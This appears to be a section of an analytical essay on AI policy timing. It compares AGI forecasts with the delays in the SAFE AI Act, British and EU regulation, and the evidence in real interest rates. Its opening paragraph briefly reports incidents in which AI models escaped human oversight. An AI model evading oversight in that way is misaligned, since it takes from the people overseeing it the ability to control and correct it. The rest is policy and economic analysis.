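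In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organisations had made a similar argument in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards (ARI, 2026). They cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and the accounts of several whistleblowers.

Forecasts may still have mattered indirectly, since Beyer's experts include people who expect AGI soon, but incidents probably mattered more. A politician can describe a break-in to voters without explaining a probability distribution, and opponents can't dismiss it as speculation. However, a legislature that acts only after incidents has no protection against a danger whose first incident is its worst.

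### Whether a law would start in time

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures wouldn't start until 18 months later. Published forecasts give a rough estimate of the chance that AGI would arrive before then.

For an early forecast, take the one Lifland and colleagues published in November 2026. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That deadline is about 13 months after early December 2026. If the chance is the same in every month, the chance of arrival within *m* months is:

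1 − (1 − *p*)^(*m*/13)

where *p* is the chance of arrival before 2028. With *p* at 35% and *m* at 18, this gives 1 − 0.65^(18/13), or about 45%. With *p* at 65%, it gives about 77%.

The LEAP experts' answers from spring 2026, a late forecast, imply about a 20% chance that AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every desk job by the end of 2039, which is 157 months away. The same method gives a chance of 1 − 0.8^(18/157), or about 3%, over 18 months.

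| When Congress passes the law | Delay before most measures start | Chance AGI comes first, early forecast | Chance AGI comes first, late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 6 months | 18–38% | 1% |
| December 2026 | 18 months | 45–77% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 18 months | 63–91% | 4% |

Congress was slower to act on AI than the first two rows suggest. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the original FRONTIER Act as fast because sponsors introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after a discussion draft. But in mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Senate was no quicker. Two senators were pressing for a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Other proposals,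 including a "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, had no timetable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

Someone who trusts the LEAP experts can treat the delay as a small risk and use the time to write better rules. Someone who trusts Lifland and colleagues should expect that the law may well start too late. A legislator doesn't have to choose between them completely. Suppose she gives the early forecast only one chance in ten of being right and uses the middle of its range, 50% before 2028, which becomes 62% over 18 months:

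0.1 × 62% + 0.9 × 3% ≈ 9%

A 9% chance that a safety law misses the event it was written for is still a good reason to shorten the delay.

These figures show only which comes first. A law could still do a lot of good after AGI arrives, and a dangerous ability could appear well before it. The emergency power to halt a model covers part of the gap, though officials need evaluators to tell them when to use it. A new regulator has to hire and train those evaluators, so some delay is unavoidable. Congress could fund the hiring and training before it agrees on the rest of the law, which would be cheap preparation of the kind that made waiting safer in the option-value example.

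### Britain and the European Union

The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer than the American sponsors to giving timing as a reason. On 30 November 2026, in a statement his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction, and used that uncertain timing as a reason to begin work on an agreement.

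Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for one.

That order is hard to reconcile with his warning. If countries agreed on the compact at the end of 2027, there would be a 35–65% chance that AGI had already arrived, according to Lifland and colleagues. A British law would cover fewer companies, but Parliament could pass it without persuading other countries first. Burnham may reasonably think a national law would achieve little while most leading companies are American or Chinese, but he could pursue the law and the compact at the same time.

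In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems. It delayed some by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rest by a year, to 2 August 2028.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, so the delay isn't good evidence of complacency about AGI. The duties also mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or controlling medical devices, which matter whether or not AGI is near. The Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, and those began to apply in August 2025.

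The delay is therefore poor evidence of what European governments believe about AGI, and better evidence of how long rules take to write and apply. The Act took years to draft before it came into force in 2024, and its last high-risk duties will start about four years after that. A government that expects to need a law in 2030 can't safely wait until 2029 to start work on it.

### What interest rates can show about investors' expectations

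Investors seldom explain their decisions in public, but economists can try to infer what they expect from prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a test based on real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, in their working paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

The idea is that people save less if they expect to be much richer soon, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. They also save less if they think they may soon be dead. Either way, borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract savings. A standard approximation is:

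*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *x*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3%. If people expected AGI to raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If they instead expected growth to stay at 2% but saw a 3% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 6%.

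The test is appealing because the prospect of AGI pushes interest rates up whether the outcome is good or bad, so an investor can know that AGI is coming without knowing whether it will make people rich or kill them.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses this reasoning. On 10 May 2023 the one-year real interest rate in the US was 1.2%, which the paper calls "utterly at odds" with AGI within twenty years. The 30-year rate, 1.6% that day, is better evidence because a one-year loan ends long before 2043.

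Low rates do suggest that investors in 2023 weren't counting on AGI. But they rule out much less than the paper claims, because a moderate chance of AGI barely changes the rate. Suppose that, with probability *q*, AGI arrives in five years and consumption then grows by 30% a year. Otherwise it grows by 2% throughout. Consumption after ten years is 4.10 times today's level with AGI and 1.22 times without it. If people value each year's consumption 1% less than the year before's, a promise of $1 in ten years is worth this many dollars today:

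0.99¹⁰ × (*q* ÷ 4.10 + (1 − *q*) ÷ 1.22)

| Chance of AGI in five years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 16.3% |

If investors were certain that AGI was coming soon, interest rates would be noticeably higher. A 10% chance would raise them by less than one percentage point, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily move them that much in either direction. Interest rates can therefore show that investors don't think early AGI is likely, but not that they consider the chance negligible.

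There are other objections to inferring from low interest rates that investors don't expect AGI soon. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. A trader who thinks rates are too low may have to hold a losing bet for years before AGI arrives, and she gains nothing from winning it if AGI kills everyone. The few investors who expect AGI soon may therefore do little to correct rates. Investors can also be wrong, as most AI researchers were about the pace of progress at the time.

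Share prices are even harder to interpret. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* found that they looked normal in 2023, but noted that AGI could enrich a company, ruin it or lead a government to seize its profits. Investors have since put far more money into AI. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, and the market valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day as a public company, 19 November 2026. Buyers could already have read the company's filing about AI doubling the pace of progress.

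RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats such investment as a useful signal because it comes from informed people with their own money at stake. The investment clearly shows that investors expect AI to be very profitable, but someone could pay that price for Anthropic's shares while expecting only excellent software and no AGI before 2050. A rise in long-term real interest rates to 7% or 8% would be harder to explain that way, since even a very profitable AI industry wouldn't by itself make the typical saver several times richer within a decade.
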